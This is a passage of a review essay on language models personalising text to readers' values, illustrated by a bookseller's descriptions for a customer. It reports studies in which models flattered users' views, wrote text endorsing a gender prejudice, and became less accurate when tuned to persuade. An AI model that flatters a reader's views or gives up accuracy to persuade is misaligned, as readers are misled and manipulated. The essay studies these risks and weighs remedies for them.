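Even when a reader's profile is accurate, it may not be right for a system to write to suit it. GRAVITY's list includes the statement that men make better political leaders than women. GPT-4o illustrated this statement with a scene in which Alex argues in a classroom debate that men are naturally better suited to politics, and his classmates agree. In the opposite scene, Priya tells a community meeting that leadership depends on skill and vision. Alex's scene is the chosen text in training for readers who supposedly agree with the statement. Dey and colleagues describe no filter for such statements. The same training could lead a model to present Clara's engineering degree as a mistake that she makes up for each August.

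The case for matching each reader's values, whatever they are, depends partly on who would otherwise choose the values. Guan and colleagues argue that a single, centrally set standard risks imposing the developers' values on everyone. They also point out that preferences from different value systems often can't be compared, so an average of everyone's preferences is a poor substitute. This matters to Ana because a system built around the majority could keep describing the books she loves as stories of people who failed to get away.

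Guan and colleagues propose that a system should serve personal preferences only within limits set by helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The risks they list include stronger gender and political biases, which could become self-reinforcing, and a more polarised society. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) raises a similar concern that personalised messages could strengthen people's beliefs and make them less open to opposing views. Singh and colleagues kept questions about values out of FSPO for much the same reason.

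These boundaries are harder to apply than they sound. In one of Guan and colleagues' examples, someone asks what happens after death. The answer for a Christian describes death as a transition to eternal life, while the answer for a non-religious person describes brain activity stopping. The answers differ in what they claim is true, not just in emphasis. An honest system could say "Christians believe" in the first answer and still draw on scripture, but some believers would find that wording cold.

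For book descriptions, the simplest safeguard is to limit what goes into the profile. Ana's love of inherited customs helps a bookseller decide how to begin the description of Clara's story. Her opinion of women in politics would rarely help describe a book, and GPT-4o would have to guess it. If it guessed wrong, she would receive text that flatters a prejudice she doesn't have. The bookseller can leave such opinions out without passing judgement on customers who hold them. A novel about a female prime minister would still be a difficult case, but a neutral description seems safer than one that endorses the reader's view.

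People's values may also change while they use a system designed to reflect them. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) compared adults who discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to adults who read a fixed AI-written response. The conversations temporarily shifted people's value priorities towards a more personal focus. If the bookseller's assistant talks to Ana before inferring her values, it may record values that the conversation helped to change.

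### Does text matched to values change minds?

Until recently, there was little direct evidence on this. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly personalised its messages. Most newer experiments match messages to readers' politics, religion or demographics rather than to a full value profile.

The political study that Akbulut and colleagues summarised, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), is by far the largest. Models tried to change people's opinions in three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Using information about the person increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method of personalising added more than one point. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with a basic instruction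 to be persuasive. Moral reframing, which recasts an argument to appeal to the listener's moral values, did worse than the basic instruction. The settings that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that, in a study by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 with personal information had 81.2% higher odds of persuading someone than a human without it. This comparison changes both the persuader and the information, so it doesn't show how much the information contributed.

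*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) measured donations in two experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans. Participants read six appeals for cancer charities and could give away some of a ten-cent bonus. Some appeals were matched to the participant's age, gender, politics and religiosity, some were generic, and others suited a very different person. In the first experiment, matched appeals raised no more than generic ones. In the second, they received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic appeals, a small standardised difference of 0.12.

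A wrong profile had a clearer effect on people's ratings. In the second experiment, GPT-4.5's matched appeals were rated no more persuasive than its generic ones (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7), but its mismatched appeals scored about 0.4 points lower, at 4.55. The mismatch was extreme, since an older religious conservative man would see an appeal written for a young secular liberal woman. A bookseller's errors would usually be smaller, but the result is a good reason to send Ana the neutral description when there is little evidence about her.

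Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, tried to hold the facts constant and change only the framing. Their 336 participants discussed American defence spending with one of three chatbots. On an eight-point scale, support for spending fell by 0.44 points among those whose chatbot favoured cuts, fell by 0.25 among those with a neutral chatbot and rose by 0.18 among those whose chatbot favoured increases. Only the result for the chatbot that favoured increases differed significantly from the neutral one. The two persuasive chatbots had instructions to argue for a side as well as to appeal to fiscal conservatism, so framing was not the only difference.

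Wise and colleagues also report a backfire effect, in which people whose values clashed with the framing moved away from the chatbot's position, but the evidence is weak. Twelve of 35 conservatives wanted more spending after talking to the chatbot that favoured cuts, but so did nine of 35 after talking to the neutral one. Among liberals who talked to the chatbot that favoured increases, 37% moved towards its position and 11% moved away.

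Together, these effects are small for any one reader, but they could matter to a campaign that reaches millions of people or a shop that writes every description Ana sees. None of these experiments followed readers through months of matched text.

### Remedies

Wang and colleagues tested one remedy directly. Before answering, the model had to consider whether the profile and retrieved chats were really necessary for the request. These are the averages for the five models they tried:

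| Score out of 100 | No information | Profile and chats | The same, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding irrelevant detail | 99.9 | 52.9 | 90.8 |
| Including useful options | 80.5 | 35.1 | 43.2 |
| Avoiding sycophancy | 81.3 | 12.0 | 40.3 |

The check removed most of the irrelevant details, and Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 15.6 to 91.0 on that measure. It did much less to reduce narrowing and flattery, which makes sense because a model can easily identify a police career as irrelevant to GDP, but Ana's values are relevant to Clara's story. A relevance check would keep them, along with any narrowing or flattery they cause. Selecting individual values for each request, as Poole and Jahanbakhsh did, is a finer version of the same remedy and has the same limit.

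A second approach is to settle the facts before applying the profile. The bookseller could keep the neutral description as a fixed list of facts, let the profile affect only order and emphasis, and check the result against the list. Wen and colleagues' rules for fact-checks follow this principle, though their trained model still made some factual errors. In the study by Chan and colleagues, the models adapted the text and added explanations in a single step, which created more opportunity for errors. But accurate facts don't prevent the kind of manipulation Yun and colleagues warn about.

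Readers could also correct their own profiles. Wang and colleagues recommend telling people when a system uses their information and letting them opt out or delete it, but they didn't test these controls. When they reversed the preferences in a profile, the answer nearly always changed, which adds to Sorensen and colleagues' evidence that an edit would work.

Editing the profile is a good way to fix wrong guesses, such as that Ana cares about faith, but it may increase mirroring. Jain and colleagues had participants rate how far explanations of political topics reflected their own views. The explanations moved towards a person's views, by roughly 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale, only when the model had inferred those views correctly. A corrected profile would therefore give a model more to agree with. The bookseller could also offer Ana a button that shows the neutral description.
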